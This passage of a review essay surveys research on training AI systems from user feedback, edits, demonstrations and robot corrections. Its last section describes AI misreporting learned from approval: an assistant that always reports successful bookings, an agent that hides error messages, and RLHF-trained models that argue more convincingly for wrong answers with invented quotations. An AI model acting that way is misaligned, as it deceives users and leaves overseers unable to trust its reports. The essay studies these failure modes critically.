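Less knowledgeable users are also likely to give vaguer feedback, which helped models fix fewer errors. For Qwen3-8B, feedback that explained the fix raised the share of errors resolved by about 32 percentage points. Pointing out the problem without explaining the fix raised it by 17 points, and saying only "wrong" raised it by 10. For Gemini-3-Flash, saying only "wrong" raised the share by only about three points overall, and it made the model worse at repairing answers that confused cause and effect. All these complaints were justified, so the test doesn't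 show what happens when a user objects to a correct answer.

The real conversations don't settle this either, because the check was whether a revision addressed the complaint. Suppose the woman with weak kidneys tells the chatbot that its correct dose is too low. A revision that raises the dose addresses her complaint but makes the answer dangerous. The revisions made with feedback also had an advantage, since the model had already seen the complaint they would be judged on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only an approximation on real conversations.

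Human checks suggest that the automatic measure is rough. On 94 examples with planted errors, people's verdicts agreed closely with it (kappa = 0.81), but on 63 real examples, kappa was only 0.24. If the people and the automatic judge each accepted four revisions in five, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on 76% of cases, compared with 68% expected by chance.

This also weakens the evidence that judges overlook real corrections. The researchers used the same measure to select the 215 cases in which only the revision with feedback counted as a success. Where the measure was wrong, the judge may have been right to prefer the other revision. The result with planted errors is more convincing because people largely agreed with the measure there.

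A biased judge does not fully explain what Liu and colleagues found either. GPT-4 scored both of their benchmarks, so a general bias against answers based on feedback should have lowered the MT-Bench scores too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the feedback, although they expect their findings to carry over to training. An accurate complaint probably helps a model repair the answer it concerns, but training on many complaints probably also teaches the model to treat individual users' wishes as if everyone shared them.

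### Filtering complaints and praise

Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat into five levels of satisfaction. They discarded the unclear feedback and used the rest to train a reward model called WildReward.

| Level | Example | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
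| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

This left about 186,000 examples. From them, WildReward learns to predict the probability that a response's score y will exceed 1, 2 and 3, and adds these probabilities to give a reward:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

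If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 2.7.

Although the labels measure user satisfaction, they seem to contain some information about correctness. On a difficult test of whether reward models prefer factual answers to better-presented wrong ones, the larger version of WildReward scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. But some of that information may have come from gpt-oss-120b, the model that assigned the labels, rather than from users. When a follow-up message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the response for itself and label a good one as positive engagement or a poor one as rejection.

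Peng and colleagues also dealt with users who complained when a model rightly refused a harmful request. They had gpt-oss-120b check whether the model had refused and whether the request was harmful, and they corrected about 572 labels, only 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the smaller WildReward reward model scored a justified refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But on harmless requests, it scored a helpful answer above a refusal in only 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%.

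Complaints about justified refusals are relatively easy to filter out, because a model can often recognise a harmful request. Other unjustified complaints are harder. If a woman with weak kidneys objects that the chatbot asked for a blood test instead of recommending a dose, her message looks like any other complaint about an unhelpful answer, and only someone with the relevant medical knowledge can tell that the chatbot was right.

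### Learning different things from different feedback

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address the vegan pasta problem by deciding how widely each piece of feedback should apply. In their system, SLIFT, a model splits a message into separate points and compares each one with the original request. V is the set of fully valid answers to that request, and V_c is the set of those that also satisfy point c.

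- A point is a Fix if V_c = V, meaning that every valid answer has to satisfy it. Correcting a factual error is an example.
- It is a Spec if only some valid answers satisfy it, such as a request to explain the idea with a kitchen analogy.
- It is Null if it gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, for example because it is vague, conflicts with the request or asks for something unrelated.

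SLIFT trains one component on the Fixes, the feedback that justifies changing the model's default behaviour for everyone. A second component reads the resulting answer and decides whether a Spec refinement would suit the request. Null points have no positive effect on training. When Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to sort feedback from the WildReward data, it labelled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null.

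Keeping the two kinds of update separate helped modestly. Training the default behaviour of a second model, Ministral3-14B, on both Fixes and Specs lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 69.7% to 67.6% and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general response quality, from 66.4% to 64.6%.

The definitions should also exclude mistaken corrections. No valid answer gives the wrong dose, so if a user demands a wrong dose, V_c is empty and the point should be labelled Null. But the original version of the model being trained assigns the labels. If it can't identify the right dose, it may label the user's mistake a Fix, and training would then teach that mistake as default behaviour.

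Experiments with simulated users can hide such problems. Li and colleagues used another model to assess the feedback and found relevant, well-supported, specific and actionable feedback in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones. The gap was almost as large after they matched the types of task.

### Thanks, silence and further questions

A polite user may thank an assistant that has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model to interpret users' reactions, mostly with labels from the WildReward data. The model classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. It also classified "I guess that'll do" as praise. Sarcasm causes a similar problem, since "Brilliant, another recipe with peanuts" sounds positive unless the reader knows that the user is allergic to peanuts.

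A second version learned from a larger model's labels, including labels for artificial examples of sarcasm and polite disappointment, but it still sometimes mistook thanks for approval. Kongsilp used it to choose training examples for a shopping assistant that served simulated customers and was retrained every night. In three of five runs, the assistant's performance collapsed after the first night. A third version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. With that version, four of five runs stayed close for two weeks to the results of training on true outcomes, though performance later declined. The assistants were very small models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in commercial chatbots.

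Understanding the customer's tone did not help when the customer could not see the result. In a simulated customer-service test, customers saw the conversation but not the database where the assistant carried out their requests. The third version interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it.

For the same reason, silence is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, users complain about half of the errors they notice, and they mistakenly complain about 5% of correct answers. The table shows how much users' complaints and silence reveal at two levels of ability to notice errors.

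| Errors that users notice | Chance of being correct if there is no complaint | Chance of being correct if there is a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 23% |
| 10% | 70% | 70% |

The figures are invented. In the second row, users complain about 5% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, so neither silence nor a complaint is evidence of whether an answer is correct.

A follow-up question may show that the user has accepted an error. If the woman with weak kidneys asks how to divide the dose over the day, she is assuming the dose is right. The instructions for WildReward's labels warn against treating a follow-up question as satisfaction, but a later step partly reverses this by relabeling a neutral message as positive if it is close to a message of praise and on a similar topic. Peng and colleagues checked 20 such cases and found that 90% supported the assumption behind the relabeling.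 But if the woman thanks the chatbot in her next message, the system could count her question as further evidence that the dose was right.

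## Learning from demonstrations and corrections

Users must be able to recognise a good result to rate one and produce a good result to demonstrate one, and many people can do only one of these. For example, someone who cannot write code can spot a misplaced button. A nurse can bandage a wrist well but be unable to tell from a list of planned joint angles whether a robot will do the same.

Choices and rankings suit people who can recognise a good result but not produce it, while demonstrations suit those who can do the task but cannot judge the system's attempt, perhaps because they cannot see or read it. To make a correction, the user has to notice a fault and know what to put in its place, but only for the part she changes, which makes corrections attractive for users with partial knowledge. Their main weakness is that the developer cannot tell whether the user understood the parts she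 left alone.

### What an edit records

When a user edits a draft before using it, the product can store the request, the original output and the edited version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on these records. A correction typed as a chat message leaves no edited version, so the developer has to work out what the user wanted.

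- **Imitation:** train the model to write y′ when it receives x, by raising the probability π(y′|x) that it does so.
- **Preference:** treat y′ as better than y, and train the model to favour texts like y′ over texts like y.
- **Cost:** count the changes between y and y′, and train the model to write drafts that need fewer of them.

A common method for the second use is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each record it minimises

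−log σ(β log[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)])

where π_ref is the model before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as y′ becomes more likely relative to y.

The usual measure for the third use is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It measures the effort of editing rather than the importance of the edits. Suppose a chatbot drafts a message from the woman with weak kidneys to her pharmacist. Changing "Dear Sir or Madam" to "Hello Ana" takes four word changes, while changing a dose from 500 to 250 milligrams takes one. If she changes nothing, the distance is zero, the best possible score, even if she sent the draft without reading it.

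### Ten faults and three corrections

Suppose a draft has ten faults and the user notices and corrects three. The other seven have a different effect in each method.

With imitation, the edited text is the target, so training treats the seven remaining faults as part of what the user wanted.

When the original and edited texts are used as a preference pair, the faults that the user did not fix mostly cancel out. Suppose a text has ten faults, each fault i lowers its quality by w_i, and the user fixes the first three. The edited text is then better than the original by w₁ + w₂ + w₃. The other seven faults are in both texts, so the comparison contains no information about them. The cancellation is only approximate in a language model, because the probability of each passage depends on the text before it.

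A model trained to reduce the user's editing work learns to avoid the three faults that the user had to fix. A new draft with only the other seven would need no edits, so training doesn't discourage them.

Whether the seven faults disappear depends on why the user missed them. If every user has an independent 30% chance of noticing each fault, and the developer repeatedly retrains the model to imitate the edited drafts, the expected number of faults falls from 10 to 7 after one round, 4.9 after two and 1.7 after five (10 × 0.7⁵). If no user can recognise those seven, all seven remain after every round. This calculation assumes that the model reproduces faults as often as they occur in its training text and that users add none of their own.

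A product could reduce the problem by letting users mark the passages they checked. Suppose a draft has 100 sentences, ten of them faulty. The user checks 25 sentences, which contain four of the faults, and corrects three. If the developer trains on the whole edited text, 7% of the training sentences are faulty. If the developer trains on only the marked sentences, 4% are. The developer would leave the unmarked words out of the imitation loss but keep them in the model's context.

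The developer gives up 75 sentences in this example, 69 of them correct. A mark also shows only that the user looked at the sentence, so her false positive rate still applies. The woman could reliably mark the list of her other medicines, but if she marked the dose, her mark would be no better evidence than her thumbs-up.

An older system shows that marking passages can be practical. In *Data Programming by Demonstration* (Evensen, Ge and colleagues, 2020), people marked the words that justified a label, such as "book" and "great" in a positive review. The system then proposed general rules, which the user could accept or reject. Models built this way performed about as well as those built from hand-written rules. But the marks recorded people's reasons for a label, not what they had checked, and the ten participants were data scientists with an average of 12 years' programming experience.

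### When partial edits are enough

Misra and colleagues analyse how much a model can learn from users who improve a draft without perfecting it. They write q(y′|x, y) for the probability that a user changes y into y′, and π* for an ideal model. Their main assumption is

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

One assumption is that if the ideal model is four times as likely to write y′ as y, users are four times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y. Another is that a user will turn any draft directly into the best response with at least some probability γ.

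Under these assumptions, a round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal. With γ = 0.3, at most 70% remains, as in the example where users notice each fault 30% of the time. The guarantee for imitation includes an error that more data does not remove, and this error grows as γ falls. The guarantee for preference training has no such term, but it requires the records to cover the kinds of output that the trained model might write. Learning from cost works best when the cost is easy to predict.

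These guarantees concern the text that users leave unedited, which may still be wrong. Misra and colleagues define the ideal model as the one that minimises expected editing without moving too far from the original. If users never change a wrong dose, a draft with that dose can be ideal by this definition. If they usually delete a correct warning, the ideal model tends to omit it.

The experiments used a language model, Qwen 3 32B, as the user. It edited summaries and emails written by a smaller model to fit hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "professional greeting". A "strong" user applied every preference relevant to a document, while a "weak" user applied a random selection each time. After training, the strong user edited 200 new drafts. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

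| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

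Imitation did worse when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. On summaries, training on complete edits nearly halved the editing needed, but training on partial edits barely reduced it. Preference training did better than imitation when the edits were partial, but on summaries with complete edits it left the model worse than it was before training. The last row comes from an algorithm that tried the three trained models on real requests and increasingly used the one whose drafts needed the least editing. It came close to the best method in every column. Misra and colleagues did not test training on cost because it was hard to implement.

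The weak user is the closest match in these experiments to someone who misses faults, but it is a favourable case. Its omissions were random, so every preference still appeared in many of the 10,000 or 20,000 training records, whereas a patient who cannot recognise a wrong dose will miss it every time. The case is also favourable because the hidden preferences concerned style, and users are the authority on the style they want.

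### Expert edits to medical notes

Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes can usually tell whether a statement is right, but their edits can still be harmful as training data. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun et al., 2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters from a product that drafts notes from recorded consultations. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one "ungrounded" edit, one that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a lab result that she saw on another screen. Even though the addition may be true, a model trained to imitate it without seeing the result learns to make up results.

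Because real edits of this kind are not public, the researchers built a partly artificial dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small models drafted part of each discharge summary from the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of the clinician's actual summary. Nurse practitioners judged all 25 sampled edits reasonable.

The researchers then trained each model to imitate its edited drafts. The first pair of columns below shows how well the medical terms in the models' summaries matched those in the clinicians' summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second pair shows how accurately the models' summaries reflected the patient's notes, on a scale from 1 to 5.

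| Model | Match with clinicians, before | Match with clinicians, after | Accuracy to the notes, before | Accuracy to the notes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

After training, the summaries resembled the clinicians' more closely but contained more unsupported statements. A developer who measured only the resemblance would have concluded that the training had worked.

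To fix this, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 split each edit into separate changes, compare them with the patient's notes and undo the unsupported ones. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten admissions. In 80% of cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. In 90%, the summary from the model trained on filtered edits was at least as well supported as the untrained model's. For the Gemma drafts, the filter and clinicians agreed in 78% of sampled cases on whether the notes supported a change. Some changes may also have lacked support because the public hospital records were incomplete.

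The same filter could help with lay users, because it compares an edit with the model's input and does not rely on the user's expertise. If the woman with weak kidneys adds her latest blood test result to a draft, the developer could move that fact into the request before training. The model would then learn to use a test result it has seen. But undoing unsupported edits does not find faults the user left in the draft, such as the seven unnoticed ones.

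### Learning a user's preferences from edits

An edit about taste is easier to use, since a user does not need outside knowledge to know how she likes her emails. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm called CIPHER. In PRELUDE, the system describes such preferences in words and leaves the model unchanged.

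1. The system finds the past requests most similar to the new one and retrieves the preference it stored with each.
2. A language model combines these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If she changed very little, the system stores the description it used. Otherwise, the language model writes a new description that would explain her edits, and the system stores that.

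Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. Without learning, the user's edits totaled 48,269 token changes on summaries and 31,103 on emails, where a token is a word or part of a word. CIPHER's best versions reduced these totals to 32,974 and 8,391. A system that knew the true preferences needed only 6,573 and 1,851. When the researchers inferred one preference from the early edits and applied it to every document regardless of type, the total on summaries rose to 65,218, far more than with no learning.

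The evidence from people is limited. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's summary to the best competing method's in 73.3% of the pairs. Three other people were given a preference and edited 20 outputs to fit it. They left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those from the system that knew the preference.

If a system writes down the preferences it infers from a user's edits, the user can check them even when she cannot check the output itself. A patient may be unable to judge a summary of her treatment, but she can read "prefers short sentences" and say whether it is true. She could also catch a bad inference. For example, if she lowers a dose in a draft because she misread a leaflet, the system might record that she prefers lower doses and apply this to her next prescription. A developer could guard against this by storing only preferences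 about style and format.

### A few demonstrations

Some users can supply finished examples instead of edits. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten examples. These can be texts the user has already written, new texts or heavily edited drafts.

1. The developer briefly trains the model to imitate the demonstrations.
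2. The model writes several responses to the same requests.
3. The system ranks the user's demonstrations above the current model's responses, and these above the responses of earlier versions.
4. The developer trains the model on pairs from this ranking with DPO, then returns to step 2.

This turns a handful of demonstrations into hundreds of comparisons without anyone judging the model's outputs. About 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with an output from the current model, 20% pair a demonstration with an output from an earlier version, and 10% pair outputs from two versions of the model.

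In one study, 16 people each wrote four example emails and then chose between emails that different methods had written for new tasks. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons. Ordinary imitation of the same examples won 55.5%, GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt won 51.6%, and GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had refined won 46.9%. Many participants were doctoral students used to prompting language models, so the weak result for their own prompts suggests that people find it easier to show their style than to describe it.

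DITTO assumes that the demonstrator is an expert, which is reasonable for a person's own writing style but not for facts. If the system samples ten responses per demonstration in each of four rounds, it can rank a demonstration with a wrong dose above other responses in up to 40 comparisons, including some where the other response has the right dose.

Shaikh and colleagues prove that the trained model can still do better than the demonstrations if

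J(π*) − r_demo > α KL(π̂‖π*) − α KL(π̂‖π_ref)

r_demo is the average reward of the demonstrations, π̂ is the trained model and π* is the best model. J(π*) is the best model's reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref. KL measures how far apart two models are, and α sets the size of the penalty. The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrations leave room for improvement and training brings the model close to the best one. But the reward represents the user's preferences, so "better" means better by her standards.

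### How good novices' demonstrations are

In robotics, it is clearer whether demonstrators are good enough, because anyone can see whether the robot completed the task. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues had 18 novices and four experts each try 100 times to put a mug in a box using a simulated robot hand. Novices saw either the hand's real shape, dots on its fingers, or the same dots with only those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. The experts saw the real shape.

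The researchers then trained policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One kind of policy received a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the robot's joint positions. The other received the positions of the dots and the mug. The last two columns show how often each policy placed the mug within 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

| Demonstrators | Successful demonstrations | Policy using the scan | Policy using the dots |
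|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 53% | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all dots highlighted | 59% | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger highlighted | 74% | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, real hand | 90% | 62% | 70% |

The experts' demonstrations produced better policies even though every group supplied the same number of successes, so discarding failed attempts does not make novices' data as good as experts'. One likely reason is that novices were less consistent. Those who saw the real hand varied more from one attempt to the next in how smoothly they moved it.

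Highlighting two fingers helped novices succeed more often and made their movements more consistent, but with the scan, their demonstrations produced the weakest policy. The researchers suggest that the operators relied on cues that this policy did not receive. The doctor who adds a result from another screen creates a similar mismatch, because the learner again has to copy a decision without the information behind it. The differences between the novice groups are small, and each group had only six people.

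Novices usually know what they want a robot to do. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a real robot arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, using a joystick or making gestures. When the robot replayed the demonstrations, most failures came from poor execution, such as a slipping grip or a badly aligned probe, rather than from misunderstanding the goal. The joystick worked best for picking up a peg, with 99% of replays succeeding, compared with 88% for hand guidance. Hand guidance worked best for wrapping a cable, but only 58% of those replays succeeded.

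All eight participants found guiding the robot arm by hand easiest. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice with this method than with remote control. However, guiding the arm requires strength and reach that some users lack. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) found that guided practice helped novices give better demonstrations, including on tasks they had not practised.

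### Correcting a robot while it acts

An expert who makes no mistakes never demonstrates how to recover from one. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of copying the expert correctly at each step. Its chance of making no mistakes over 100 steps is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), and after a mistake it may be in a position that no demonstration covered.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced an influential solution called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a first policy on demonstrations and lets it act. The expert then says what she would have done in each situation the policy reached, including those it reached by mistake. The developer adds the expert's answers to the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. In the original tests, policies learned to steer in a racing game from a human expert and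 to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program.

DAgger suits people who know what to do next but cannot judge a whole policy. A driver can say "steer left here" without knowing how the car will behave on the rest of the track. But she has to know the right action in situations that competent drivers seldom get into, and a novice may not know it.

A more recent system, described in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), lets users have the robot repeat a task up to a point they choose and then demonstrate the rest again. Sixteen people used it, 14 of them new to teaching by demonstration. One user had marked too few points along the way, and the robot strayed too far from the expected path while repeating the first part of the task. On the next attempt, the user went back to an earlier point and demonstrated everything from there.

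People can also correct a robot by pushing it. Early systems gave way to the push and then returned to their original plan. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about what the person wanted. The robot scores each path by a list of features Φ, such as the height of its hand, and gives each a weight θ that represents how undesirable the feature is. After a push, it updates the weights:

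θ_new = θ − α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

If the planned path had an average height of 0.8 metres and the push lowers it to 0.5, the difference is −0.3. With a learning rate α of 1, the weight on height rises by 0.3, and the robot keeps its hand lower from then on. The person needs no technical knowledge and does not have to demonstrate the whole task.

The method goes wrong when the robot's list of features omits the reason for the push. Suppose the list contains only height, and someone pushes the robot's arm 40 centimetres sideways to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. If the arm also drops two centimetres, the robot infers that the person wanted the arm lower. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for such cases. The robot compares the person's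 effort with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features on its list. A slight downward push would have lowered the arm by two centimetres, so height explains the large sideways push poorly, and the robot learns little from it.

Writing assistants could use a similar test. If none of the usual reasons explains an edit, the system could ask the user about it instead of guessing. The test detects corrections that the system cannot explain, but it may miss mistaken ones. For example, if a person pushes a robot's arm down because she wrongly believes the table is clear, a preference for keeping the arm low fully explains the push.

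*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extended this approach by interpreting several pushes together. Someone who moves the arm away from the laptop and then down towards the table may have one aim that neither push reveals alone.

### Learning from ranked failures

Some people cannot perform a task well or say what the right action would be, but can still tell which of their attempts was better. Shaikh and colleagues credit Brown and colleagues (2019) with first showing that a system can outperform the demonstrator by learning from ranked demonstrations. The method, T-REX, trains a reward model on the ranking, using the same formula as for pairwise choices between texts, except that an attempt's score is the sum of its steps' scores. The developer then trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward.

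Suppose a novice tries three times to put a mug in a box and drops it 40, 20 and 5 centimetres away. She ranks the closest attempt highest. The reward model can learn from her ranking that closer is better, and would then give the highest reward to a mug inside the box, which none of her attempts achieved. Imitating her attempts would have taught the robot to drop the mug on the table. Later work removed the need for a human ranking by adding noise to a policy and assuming that noisier versions perform worse.

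The ranking only has to be right about which attempt was better, so T-REX can learn from demonstrations that are too poor to copy. But the reward model may extrapolate whatever changed along with the ranking. If the novice also gripped the mug more tightly each time it landed closer, the robot may learn to grip it more tightly than she ever did. She could correct this if she saw the mug crack, but if the robot were handling a sealed box with something fragile inside, she might not notice the damage.

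## What happens when a model is trained on approval

The false positive rates in the earlier sections mostly describe outputs that a model wrote before it was trained on the ratings. Training makes the kinds of output that users approve more common, and if users approve some kinds of wrong answer more readily than others, those become more common too. A developer who measures a false positive rate of 30% therefore can't assume that it will stay at 30% after training on the ratings.

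### Two assistants that book equally well

Suppose an assistant makes travel bookings and succeeds 70% of the time. Users see its message but not the booking system. They approve 90% of messages that report success and 20% of those that report a failure. The table compares an assistant that reports its failures with one that always reports success.

| Policy | Bookings that succeed | Messages that users approve | Chance that an approved booking succeeded |
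|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | 70% | 69% | 91% |
| Always reports success | 70% | 90% | 70% |

The first assistant's approval rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Training on approval therefore favours the second assistant by 21 points, although it makes no more bookings. The second assistant's ratings also provide no evidence of whether a booking exists, because an approval leaves the chance at 70%. An approval of the first assistant, which is honest, raises that chance to 91%.

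The incentive to do better work also disappears, because the second assistant already has the 90% approval that an honest assistant would earn if it never failed.

Some users will discover a failure before they rate. If they discover a share d of the failures, and always reject the message when they do, the second assistant's approval is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3d). Users would have to catch more than 78% of the false reports to bring that below the honest assistant's 69%. The threshold would drop to a third if users approved 60% of honest failure reports instead of 20%.

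### A theorem about evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that such distortions are unavoidable under certain conditions. In their model, the agent sees everything, but the human evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file.

Let s be everything that happens in one run of the task and G(s) its true value to the evaluator. From what she sees, she forms a belief about what happened, and G_obs(s) is the value she expects given that belief. When she compares two runs, her choices follow the usual formula for pairwise choices, with β × G_obs as the score. Here β measures how reliably she picks the run that looks better to her. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers G_obs up to a constant, so it favours the policy that looks best to her on average. A policy's average true value is J, and its average apparent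 value is J_obs.

The evaluator can err in two directions. Her overestimation of a run is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and her underestimation is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two distortions, each relative to a policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy makes her overestimate more, and it looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy makes her underestimate less, but its true value is lower.

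The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. If, of these two measures, one policy is best only by J and another is best only by J_obs, the second must show at least one of the distortions relative to the first.

For every policy, J_obs − J equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻. The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the first, so this difference is larger for the second policy. Its average E⁺ must therefore be higher than the first policy's, or its average E⁻ must be lower.

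Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar of the two, to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work. This keeps the supervisor well informed but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

In two worked examples, an agent installs software for a user. In the first, the agent can hide error messages. If the user is too ready to believe that a clean log means nothing went wrong, training teaches the agent to hide them. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can print a long log that the user would prefer not to read. A user who suspects that silence means the agent skipped the step will reward the long log. Suspicion is therefore not a complete defence, because it can teach the agent to pad its logs instead of hiding errors.

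The theorem doesn't specify which distortion will appear or how large it will be. It concerns the best possible policy after unlimited comparisons, and real training stops well short of that. It also assumes an evaluator who weighs every possible course of events, which Lang and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They leave out agents that tell the user directly how the work went, as the booking assistant does. The theorem also fits evaluators who can't see what happened better than it fits those who lack the knowledge to judge it. The woman with weak kidneys reads every word of the chatbot's reply, so the theorem covers her only if the safe dose counts as part of the world she cannot see.

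An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly could account for what they couldn't see, and would judge the policy correctly on average. For example, users who knew that an assistant always reports success would ignore the report. But each round of training changes the policy, so users would have to keep relearning how it behaves.

A developer could model the user's beliefs and correct for them, but even perfect knowledge of those beliefs may not be enough. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, the user's choices reveal only the average value she places on the two cases. A reward that favours suppression then fits her choices as well as the correct one. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best policy. Training that allowed for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, though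 Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested how ordinary RLHF affects the judgements of real people. They used two small models of about seven billion parameters each, one answering questions about long passages and one writing programs.

The question-answering experiments tested two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers to the same kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how the students in the pilot had checked programs.

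The 35 people who evaluated answers to the questions had three minutes per output, and the ten who evaluated programs had ten minutes. They judged outputs from before and after training for 250 questions in each task, without knowing which were which. After training, approval rose, but correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
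|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The false positive rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

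The evaluators worked at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. The programming result comes from only ten students, though, and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

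A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards.

The wrong outputs had changed in ways that fit this explanation. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes started in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments consistently supported the wrong answer, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed. One faulty program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the version from before training.

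The programming result was partly built into the experiment, because Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing easy tests and then had them judged by people who write easy tests. The result with Chatbot Arena votes is more worrying, since developers use that kind of data and nobody selected it for this flaw. The question-answering experiments may also have a problem. The paper's summary of the training data lists the model's input as the question and the answer options, with no passage. This may be shorthand, but if the model didn't see the passage, it had little chance to become a better reader, and the easiest way to improve was to argue more persuasively. The control did become more accurate, so there was at least some room to improve accuracy.

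It is unclear how the results would carry over to a stronger model, which might more easily win approval by being right but might also be better at defending wrong answers. The evaluators also differed from ordinary users. They had relevant experience and earned more for correct judgements ($3 instead of $1.50 in the question task), whereas someone pressing a thumbs-up button has no such reason to be careful. But a real user can sometimes run the program and see whether it does what they need.

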